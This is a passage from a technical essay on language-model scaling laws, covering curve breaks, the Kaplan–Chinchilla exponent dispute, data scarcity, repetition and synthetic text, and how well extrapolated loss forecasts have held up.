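
With enough breaks, either formula can follow almost any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that breaks exist. Predictions of runs outside the fit are more informative. On Hoffmann's runs, Caballero and colleagues report a typical error of 0.4 percent for their formula and 1.7 percent for the additive one. The additive formula therefore leaves something out, which could be bends or the interaction between model size and data. In the 2022 paper's five series of language-model losses at growing amounts of data, a single power law with a floor predicted held-out points to within 0.2 percent, so a large break in that range is unlikely.

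### Breaks caused by a change in learning

The clearest break in a published curve of language-model loss is near the bottom of the compute range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Their curve has a lump at about 10⁻⁵ PF-days, or 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, where the best network changes from one layer to two. One PF-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is a real difference between the models, because a second layer can work on the output of the first. Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of their power-law fits. That was reasonable for predicting large models, but they could do it only because they had runs on both sides of the lump. A researcher who had trained only one-layer networks could not have known that the curve was about to change.

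The same abrupt change is unlikely to recur each time a model gains a layer, since going from 40 layers to 41 is a small step. In Kaplan's experiments, models of equal size but very different shapes had almost the same loss. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, departed clearly from the trend. Other causes could still produce further breaks.

Double descent is another real change in learning. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, then rises, then falls again. A single power law can only fall, so it can't fit this curve, but the formula of Caballero and colleagues can. Other researchers had reported a related transition where model size reaches dataset size, but Kaplan and colleagues looked for it and did not find it. They note that it may appear only when training runs far longer than normal without early stopping. It therefore has little bearing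 on models that see most of their text once.

### An exponent distorted by the counting of parameters

Other bends arise from how researchers measure, train and fit. One led to a long disagreement about how quickly the best model size grows with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With ten times the compute, the best model under Kaplan's exponent is 5.4 times as large and trains on 1.9 times as many tokens, while under an exponent of 0.5 both increase 3.2 times.

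The gap between the two predictions widens as compute grows. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's formula gives a model of roughly 800 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's methods give 40 to 70 billion. That budget was only about 600 times the compute of Kaplan's largest run, yet extrapolating to it overestimated the best model size by a factor of more than ten.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each parameter update during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and recorded losses during training. Partway through a schedule, the learning rate is still high, and the loss is higher than in a run whose schedule ends at that point. Training on less data therefore looked less effective than it was, which in Hoffmann's account biased the result toward larger models.

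Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a more important cause in how the two teams counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team excluded these parameters from N because models with different numbers of layers then fell on one trend, while Hoffmann's team included them. The choice hardly matters for a large model, but embeddings can make up most of the parameters in a small one.

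The size of the effect follows from the shape of the network. The embeddings take up the vocabulary size times the network's width. If the ratio of width to depth stays fixed, the remaining parameters grow as the cube of the width, so the embeddings grow as their cube root. From the models in Hoffmann's study, Pearce and Song estimate

N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3),

where N excludes the embeddings. They put this total into Hoffmann's loss formula, redefine compute as 6ND with the smaller N, and find the value of N that gives the lowest loss at each budget. The result is not a power law. The table evaluates its local exponent, the slope at one point of the log-log curve, with the refitted constants.

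| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings' share of all parameters | Local exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 10⁵ | 96% | 0.83 |
| 10⁶ | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10⁷ | 51% | 0.85 |
| 10⁸ | 18% | 0.61 |
| 10⁹ | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1% | 0.52 |

To imitate Kaplan's study, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion and fitted one power law to the best of them. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The underlying curve looked straight even though its local exponent varies between about 0.5 and nearly 1.

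They also trained real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Switching from Kaplan's learning-rate schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's team had expected it to fall. These models were tiny and used a context of only 16 tokens, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of parameter counting than about schedules in large models.

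Porian and colleagues gave a partly different explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected three problems: the compute count left out the last layer, the warmup period was too long for small models, and the optimizer settings had not been tuned for each scale. With all three corrected, their exponent agreed with Hoffmann's. The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so the first correction overlaps with Pearce and Song's. Both teams found that learning-rate decay was not the main cause of the discrepancy.

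The episode also matters for loss forecasts. Pearce and Song trace much of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents for loss against compute to the same counting at small scale and to Kaplan's omission of a loss floor. An exponent can look constant over many orders of magnitude and still hold only for the sizes and definitions used to fit it.

### A predicted breakdown and a change of recipe

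A scaling law describes models trained by one recipe, and developers change their recipes. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 led to a prediction about where one recipe would fail. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their own laws would eventually contradict each other. The first gives the loss of compute-efficient training, with C in PF-days:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050.

The second gives the lowest loss that a large model can reach with D tokens:

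L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095.

Under their recipe most new compute goes into larger models, so the number of tokens grows slowly, as about 2 × 10¹⁰·C^0.27. Substituting this into the second law gives a limit that falls as C^(−0.026), about half as fast as the first law. At some budget the first law must therefore predict a loss lower than the data allow. Taking logarithms and writing c for log₁₀ C, the two laws meet when

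0.050·(8.49 − c) = 0.095·(13.73 − 10.30 − 0.27c),

which gives c ≈ 4.05. Kaplan and colleagues put the meeting point at about 10⁴ PF-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. Because the lines cross at a shallow angle, small changes in the constants move the crossing a long way. The same paper gives a second version of the token formula, 4 × 10¹⁰·C^0.26, and with that version the crossing is near 10⁵ PF-days. Kaplan's team warned that the figures could be off by an order of magnitude either way.

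They also conjectured that the crossing might be the point at which models have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

The contradiction depends mostly on how slowly the data grow. If tokens grow as C^0.5, the data limit falls as C^(−0.0475), nearly as fast as the first law, and the crossing moves to about 10³⁹ PF-days. A milder conflict remains because the models now grow more slowly. Kaplan's law for model size has an exponent of 0.076, so if N also grows as C^0.5, the size limit falls as C^(−0.038). The best division between size and data makes both limits fall as C^(−0.042). On Kaplan's own formulas, the exponent of 0.050 therefore still had to fall slightly at some point, but not by half.

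Megatron-Turing NLG soon reached almost exactly the amount of compute at the predicted crossing, using about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens. Its developers followed the usual practice of the time, training a very large model on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a third less compute and about five times as much text, and it beat the larger model on most of the benchmarks they compared.

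The refitted constants imply that, with the best split between model size and training data, a developer could reach the loss they predict for Megatron-Turing NLG with about a third of the compute, and the loss they predict for Gopher with about half. These results agree with *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that Hoffmann's scaling law reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the largest scales of the time.

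Kaplan's team was right that their recipe would run into trouble. If tokens grow only as C^0.27, the data penalty in the refitted formula falls as C^(−0.099) and eventually dominates the reducible loss. With the best division of compute between model size and data, the penalty falls as C^(−0.178). Anyone who had kept to the recipe would have seen the curve bend toward slower progress, and might have mistaken the bend for a general limit of language models.

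The stronger conjecture, that language models reach their best performance near the crossing, was wrong. Models have kept improving at much larger compute budgets, including Grok 4's, which was nearly 600 times the budget at the crossing. It is harder to judge whether 1.7 nats per token was a good estimate of the entropy. Kaplan's text has about 4.3 characters per token, so the estimate is about 0.40 nats per character. This lies between the best losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report for recent web text and for the older C4 collection, but a proper test would need Kaplan's own text.

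The choice of optimizer can also change the slope of a curve. Ferbach and colleagues compared AdamW, the standard choice, with a new optimizer called ADANA, which retains information from earlier training steps for longer as training goes on. AdamW needed up to 40 percent more compute to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage grew with scale. Muon, another alternative, also beat AdamW, but its advantage shrank as the models grew.

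If developers switch optimizers partway through a series of increasingly large models, the combined losses can show a bend even when the losses for each optimizer follow a smooth curve. A change in how they divide compute between parameters and tokens can have the same effect.

### Curvature in Hoffmann's frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues observed a slight curvature in their frontier, the line of lowest losses at each compute budget. The curvature remains unexplained. In an appendix, they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the frontier and obtained different projections. The best model size also grew more slowly at high budgets than a power law would predict. They warned that their results might still overestimate the best size of very large models.

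On log-log axes, the loss frontier must curve somewhat unless the irreducible loss is subtracted. The curvature in the best model size needs another explanation, because Hoffmann's formula makes that relation exactly straight. It cannot come from the same counting error as in Kaplan's study, because Hoffmann's team included the embeddings.

One piece of evidence for curvature has weakened since 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, which fits the full loss formula, gave an exponent of 0.46, lower than the other two methods gave. They attributed the difference to curvature combined with a fitting procedure that gave little weight to low-compute runs. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.51, so most of the gap came from the faulty original fit. The curvature that Hoffmann's team saw directly in the training curves does not depend on that fit.

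The additive formula can distort the frontier in another way. *Skaling* compares it with

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which becomes Hoffmann's formula when k = 1. For any other k, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. On two large grids of training runs, the additive formula was accurate in the middle but had errors of several percent in the corners, where a model had far too much or far too little text for its size. Some corners came out too high and others too low, a pattern that a missing interaction would produce. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their refit came from a corner of this kind.

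These errors affect advice about large models. At the compute of frontier models, the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the two formulas differ by up to a factor of 100, and *Skaling* finds that its own formula matches the measured ratios more closely. But under the new formula, the best model size is still an exact power law of compute, and the reducible loss falls with a constant exponent of k·αβ/(α + β), so the formula can correct a wrong slope but cannot produce the bend that Hoffmann's team reported.

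Adding a second power law, as Ferbach and colleagues did, would bend the loss curve, but tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not settle whether one is needed. The published evidence is compatible with either slight curvature in the loss or none.

How much a bend matters depends on which fitted curve it affects. An error in the predicted best model size has little effect, because the loss changes little near the optimum. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

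Curvature in the reducible loss itself has a much larger effect. Suppose the exponent is 0.178 at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the largest of Hoffmann's fixed compute budgets, and changes steadily from there. The table shows how this changes the compute needed to reach the worked example's target, a reducible loss of about 0.0045 nats.

| Change in exponent per tenfold increase in compute | Compute requirement (FLOP) |
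|---|---|
| +0.005 | About 10³¹ |
| 0 | 2.8 × 10³² |
| −0.005 | About 10³⁵ |
| −0.01 | Never reached |

In the last case the exponent reaches zero near 10³⁹ FLOP, when the reducible loss is still about 0.010 nats. The same drift across Hoffmann's fixed budgets would move the reducible loss at most 2 percent away from a straight line, which is about the noise in a single run of the earlier five-run example. Averaging many runs could reveal a bend this small if researchers knew the floor exactly, but a modest error in the floor would hide it.

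## What happens when training data runs short

The scaling law behind the Direct Approach assumes that a model sees every training token only once, so a compute requirement implies a text requirement. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute-optimal number of tokens is about 8.4·(C/6)^0.487, so training with ten times the compute takes 3.1 times as much text. Hoffmann's unrounded constants give 0.77·(C/6)^0.544, or 3.5 times as much. The table applies both formulas to Grok 4's estimated compute and to the compute required for a model to pass off two lengths of text as human, with a judge's slowdown of 53.

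| Target | Compute, refit (FLOP) | Tokens, refit | Compute, Hoffmann (FLOP) | Tokens, Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9.4 × 10¹³ |
| One average paper (5,600 tokens) | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Worked example (21,000 tokens) | 2.8 × 10³² | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 × 10³⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of high-quality human text is about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens. The worked example needs 57 times that amount with the refit and about 5,700 times with Hoffmann's constants. Compute-optimal training would use up the stock at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the refit, 140 times Grok 4's estimated compute, or at 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with Hoffmann's constants, 14 times Grok 4's. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast from trends in dataset size that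 training datasets would become as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

### The data-limited plateau

Suppose a developer has D tokens, trains on each of them once, and spends all further compute on larger models. The data penalty B/D^β then stays constant. Since N = C/(6D), the loss is

L(C) = E + B/D^β + A·(6D/C)^α.

As compute grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. With the estimated stock of 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, the data penalty B/D^β is 0.0095 nats using the refit and 0.028 using Hoffmann's constants. Both exceed the worked example's target of 0.0045 nats, so no model trained on that stock could reach the target, however large it was. A developer would need at least 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens using the refit, which is eight times the stock, or 640 times the stock using Hoffmann's constants.

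The curve flattens gradually. The local exponent of the reducible loss equals α times the size penalty's share of that loss. It is still 0.178 when the text runs out, the same as on the compute-optimal curve, and then falls as the size penalty shrinks.

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss with unlimited fresh text (nats) | Reducible loss with 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens (nats) | Local exponent with 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens |
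|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10²⁸ | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | 0.178 |
| 7 × 10²⁹ | 0.0129 | 0.0140 | 0.112 |
| 7 × 10³⁰ | 0.0086 | 0.0115 | 0.061 |
| 7 × 10³¹ | 0.0057 | 0.0104 | 0.030 |
| 7 × 10³² | 0.0038 | 0.0099 | 0.014 |

How much the data shortage matters depends on the target. To match human text for the length of one paper, a model needs a reducible loss of about 0.017 nats. With the refitted constants, a developer limited to the existing stock of text could reach that loss by training a larger model, using 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10²⁹. With Hoffmann's constants, the existing stock is too small to reach even this easier target.

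*Practical Scaling Laws* argues that the plateau itself is too optimistic. A very large model can memorize a fixed set of text and then do worse on new text, but in Hoffmann's formula a larger N always lowers the loss. The paper proposes

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^g/U^d.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. D now counts every training token, including repeats, while U counts only unique tokens. The last term of h grows with model size, so each amount of unique text has a best model size, and larger models have higher loss even with unlimited compute. This formula had a lower typical error than five earlier ones in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs, but its constants depend on the training recipe, and a better recipe can change the best model size.

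### What a repeated token is worth

Developers can also train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure the value of repetition. They replaced D in Hoffmann's formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

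where R is the number of epochs after the first and R* sets how slowly repeats lose their value. They found R* ≈ 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion.

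If the same formula held for the whole stock of human text, repetition could lower the data penalty to 0.0034 nats, just below the worked example's target. The developer would need about 2.3 × 10³³ FLOP, eight times the original requirement, and about 38 epochs. But Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text, using a similar formula with a constant of 5.3. With this discount, the size penalty can't fall below 0.0053 nats, so the target is again unreachable.

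Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, traced the parameter discount to a poor baseline. Muennighoff's team had fitted the underlying formula to losses from Hoffmann's study rather than to their own runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted it to the team's single-epoch runs, the constant rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which nearly eliminates the discount. The refit also reversed the advice for spending extra compute, from training for more epochs to training larger models.

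Effective-data formulas have a further limitation: in them, a repeat can never raise the loss. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeats as full tokens and add a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^g)^κ.

They fitted this law to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters trained for up to 16 epochs. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, going from one epoch to eight cuts the data penalty from 1.41 to 0.58 nats and adds an overfitting penalty of 0.13. Going on to sixteen cuts the data penalty only to 0.43 but raises the overfitting penalty to 0.48, so the model gets worse. On multi-epoch runs, this law explained 99 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best setup under this law was 2.2 billion parameters and three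 epochs. A model trained that way had a loss 0.09 nats lower than one trained with the best setup under Muennighoff's law.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens, repetition increased loss by about 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = R·N/U. For a fixed amount of repetition (R) and unique text (U), z grows with model size (N), so larger models tolerate less repetition. On a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

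*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* keeps Muennighoff's type of formula but lets R* fall as model size and tokens per parameter increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, its fit gives R* ≈ 4 for 600 million parameters and, by extrapolation, 1.5 for 7 billion. Chai and Xiong instead found that repeats kept more of their value when models had more tokens per parameter. They attribute the conflict to how the value of a repeat is measured. If it is inferred from a fitted law, small errors in loss become large errors in effective data wherever the curve is flat. Their own values come from measured single-epoch curves, so they are the better evidence on this point.

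### Repetition at the size of the stock

These laws agree fairly well on small models but differ enormously at the scale where human text would run out. The table shows how a second epoch on 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens would change the loss of a model with 2.9 × 10¹³ parameters, the compute-optimal size for that much text. Every row uses the refit's value for fresh text, and the conversion from bits per byte assumes 4.7 bytes per token.

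| Law | Change in loss from a second epoch (nats) |
|---|---|
| Fresh text instead of repeats | −0.0021 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R* = 15 | −0.0021 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | −0.0021 |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | −0.0002 |
| Chai and Xiong | +0.002 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | +0.14 |

The model in this calculation is thousands of times larger than any in the fits, so none of these figures is a credible forecast. Their spread shows how little the experiments constrain estimates of repetition's effect at that scale. Muennighoff's largest repeated dataset in the comparison above had 44 billion unique tokens, about 1/9,000 of the estimated stock.

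The two rows for Lovelace and colleagues differ only in weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and so limits memorization. In their experiments, strong weight decay cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70 percent but raised the loss of models trained for one epoch. This moderate effect becomes an 8,000-fold difference in the penalty when extrapolated.

The point at which more compute stops helping also depends on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and with 500 million unique tokens their fitted loss stopped improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in an earlier recipe. On 100 million tokens of web text, that recipe's loss reached a minimum of 3.35 nats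 near 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. Adjusting the learning rate and weight decay for each scale and averaging the predictions of several models lowered the loss to 3.27 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰, with steady gains from additional compute. A plateau measured under one recipe can therefore be well above the lowest loss the data allow. But both results come from small datasets, where the data penalty is large and leaves much more room for better training to lower the loss.

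### Repetition inside a dataset

Large datasets also contain accidental repeats, because filters miss some copies. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from such repetition in models of 34 to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90 percent of the training tokens came from documents used once and 10 percent from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They kept these shares and the total compute constant and varied only the size of the pool, and therefore how often each document in it was repeated.

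Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, where it raised the loss by 1.0 to 4.2 percent. A model can easily memorize a tiny pool, and a large pool repeated a few times is nearly as good as fresh text. A medium-sized pool is small enough to distort what the model learns but too large to memorize easily. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. In that case, the largest model only matched the loss that 67 percent of its compute would have reached without repetition. The same peak appears in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it isn't specific to language models.

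The share of compute wasted grew with scale, from 19 percent for the smallest model to 33 percent for the largest, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Over that hundredfold range of compute, worst-case repetition would lower a fitted exponent by about 4 percent. This trend is also unsafe to extrapolate. Chudnovsky and colleagues fit the worst number of repeats as 2.31 × 10¹⁰·N^(−0.96), which falls to one at about 62 billion parameters, where no data would be repeated and so repetition could cause no harm. They accept that the formula must fail for large models.

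### Rewritten and synthetic text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a document, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, instead of repeating it. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law in which the floor E depends on the share of rewritten text, and they counted the compute spent on rewriting.

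In one set of experiments, natural text was plentiful and an outside model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote some of it. A fit to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP predicted that the best share of rewritten text at 10²² FLOP would be 32 percent. A model with 22 billion parameters trained on that mixture came within 1.1 percent of the predicted loss and scored 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for natural text alone. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* had projected that paraphrasing would stop helping at 7 billion parameters, so this result counts against that extrapolation. It doesn't show that rewriting creates new information, because the rewriting model had been trained with about ten times as much compute as the larger model and on far more program code. A third of the average improvement came from the test on code. On C4, an older collection of web text, the rewrites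 made almost no difference.

The other set of experiments is closer to a real shortage. Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens, trained a rewriter of the same size as the final model on those tokens, and used 7 million tokens of outside examples to teach it to rewrite. With natural text alone, models of up to 3 billion parameters got worse after about three epochs. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at every model size. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent when there was enough compute for three epochs to 71 percent when there was enough for 24. Little outside knowledge entered the data, so the gain probably comes from the model extracting more from the same text.

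Smaller studies also favor synthetic text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rephrasing 200 million tokens improved on a baseline with carefully tuned repetition and weight decay. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), generating text from a limited corpus yielded 3.7 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition at 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 times as many at 2 billion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found the best benchmark scores when 60 to 80 percent of tokens were synthetic, but concluded that original web text was still needed for commonsense reasoning and linguistic variety.

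Multiplying the data supply by a constant lowers the plateau but doesn't remove it. If rewriting made the stock worth 3.5 times as many fresh tokens, the refit's data penalty would level off at 0.0060 nats instead of 0.0095, still above the worked example's target. For the loss to stay on the original curve, the effective supply would have to grow 3.1-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 57 times the present stock at 2.8 × 10³² FLOP. None of these experiments tests whether rewriting can keep multiplying the supply like this.

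### New data means a new curve

People usually respond to forecasts of a shortage by pointing out that models can learn from more than human text. Villalobos and colleagues suggest synthetic data, transfer from fields with more data, and more efficient learning. Images and video are another large source, and models can also improve through feedback on their own attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in program code could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the model only on natural language.

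This reply weakens the case for a hard limit, but it also weakens the original forecast, because a scaling law's constants depend on the data used to fit it. Stricter filtering alone changes them. When Lovelace and colleagues moved from a general web collection to a version filtered for educational value, the fitted floor fell from 1.84 to 1.69 nats and the size exponent rose from 0.30 to 0.36. The drop in the floor is more than 30 times the worked example's target.

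Code scales differently from natural text. Luo and colleagues tested three ratios at 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and found the lowest loss at about 150 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 for natural text. With their constants for Hoffmann's formula, ten times the compute needs 4.2 times as much code. Compute-optimal training would exhaust the 1.2-trillion-token corpus they started from at about 3 × 10²² FLOP, far below the largest current runs. Adding natural language to the code helped at small budgets and hurt at large ones, so a developer relying on small training runs could have chosen the wrong mixture for a large model. Scaling depends on the data in vision models too. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports constants that differ widely between collections of images and video.

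The Direct Approach's target is a loss on human text, so training on video helps reach it only if it also improves predictions of text, and researchers would have to measure by how much. Learning from feedback is even further from the original curve, because it raises a reward or success rate and may not lower the loss on human text at all. Developers can fit new curves for these sources, but a compute requirement calculated from Hoffmann's training runs does not apply to them.

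## Predictions tested against larger models

Several teams have used a scaling law to predict the loss of a much larger model and then trained that model, and most report errors below 1 percent of the loss. These results are only limited evidence that distant forecasts are reliable, partly because 1 percent of the loss is a large error at the scales that matter.

### Forecasts made before the result

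The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant term for irreducible loss to runs that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results from that run, it used the fit to predict the model's final loss on an internal codebase excluded from the training data. The report calls the prediction highly accurate and plots the final loss close to the fitted curve, but gives no error figure. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders know how the smaller runs' compute compares with GPT-4's, but not the absolute amount for either.

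Meta forecast benchmark scores rather than loss for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The forecast extrapolated over a similar distance, four orders of magnitude, and slightly underestimated the final scores. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, Meta first predicted how much probability the model would give to correct answers, then converted this into accuracy. The second step also used the older Llama 2 models, so not all of the forecast came from the small runs.

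More recently, Marin, an open research project, trained the Delphi models and published a forecast for the largest of them before running it. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. Marin then did the same for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token (here 16 billion out of 129 billion). *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252, and the model finished with a lower loss. Marin welcomed the result, but in a test of the scaling law, a loss below the forecast is still a prediction error.

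*Predict before you train* lists every prediction, so its test is the easiest to examine. The researchers fitted Hoffmann's formula to 136 runs of models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, and then trained five larger models.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of largest fitted budget | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
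| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error is 0.26 percent, but the loss falls by only 3.5 percent from the smallest model in the table to the largest. A guess of 0.77 for all five models would have been within about 2 percent every time.

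The errors also drift. From the second model to the fifth, the law predicted a fall of 0.0165, about a third more than the measured 0.0123. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for trends like this before relying on a fit for a larger budget, because such a trend can be a sign that the slope or floor is changing. Four points are too few to establish that here. Repeated data could also be the cause, since the large models went through the data about 2.8 times and the fitted runs less than once.

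The accurate forecasts didn't determine the irreducible loss either. Values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the small runs almost equally well, so the largest model's reducible loss could be anywhere between 0.56 and 0.76.

### Tests on runs that already existed

Most other tests are retrospective. Researchers take a finished set of runs, hold out the largest ones, and fit the law to the rest. This takes much less compute and lets them compare several formulas fairly on the same data.

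*Skaling* makes the most thorough comparison of this kind. It sorted a published collection of runs into 14 groups by ratio of tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group for testing. On these 112 runs, the average error was 2.34 percent for Hoffmann's additive formula and 0.60 percent for the paper's own formula, which lets the benefit of data depend on model size. The additive formula did worst at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, where its error was 3.47 percent, compared with 0.77 percent for a plain power law in compute fitted separately to each group. Errors in this range matter because it includes compute-optimal training, and the transformative-AI estimates follow the compute-optimal curve. On Hoffmann's own runs, however, the additive formula and the paper's formula were about equally accurate.

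The new formula's advantage was less consistent at longer extrapolations. On seven runs well beyond the collection in both model size and amount of data, its error was 2.31 percent, compared with 2.46 percent for the additive formula. On three distant runs from a second collection, at about ten times that collection's largest budget, the new formula's error was 0.70 percent, compared with 5.17 percent for the additive one.

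The first collection came from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced the Farseer law. The paper reported an error of 0.47 percent for a model with 25.1 billion parameters and an average error of 0.50 percent across its distant runs, compared with 2.68 percent for Hoffmann's formula. *Skaling* fitted the Farseer law to the same collection and got an average error of 2.43 percent on the seven distant runs. Trying several optimizers, including the original fitting code, did not substantially improve the fit. The two papers may have fitted and tested on slightly different runs, but a fivefold gap suggests that a forecast's accuracy can depend on who does the fitting.

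Two smaller tests had similarly low errors. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on new data mixtures, with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute used in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points.

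### The hundred-thousandfold extrapolation

The longest extrapolation in the literature is in the broken-power-law paper by Caballero and colleagues, who state that their formula accurately extrapolates "downstream performance" to more than 100,000 times the largest fitted scale. This would be the best evidence available for long extrapolations if it were an independent test on a new task.

Caballero and colleagues reused the points from OpenAI's published plot of loss on its own codebase, measured in bits per word. They fitted their formula to the smaller models and checked it against the one remaining point, GPT-4 itself. They call this loss downstream because the code was not in the training data, but it still measures next-token prediction, not whether a model can do a programming task. They give no error figure for this fit.

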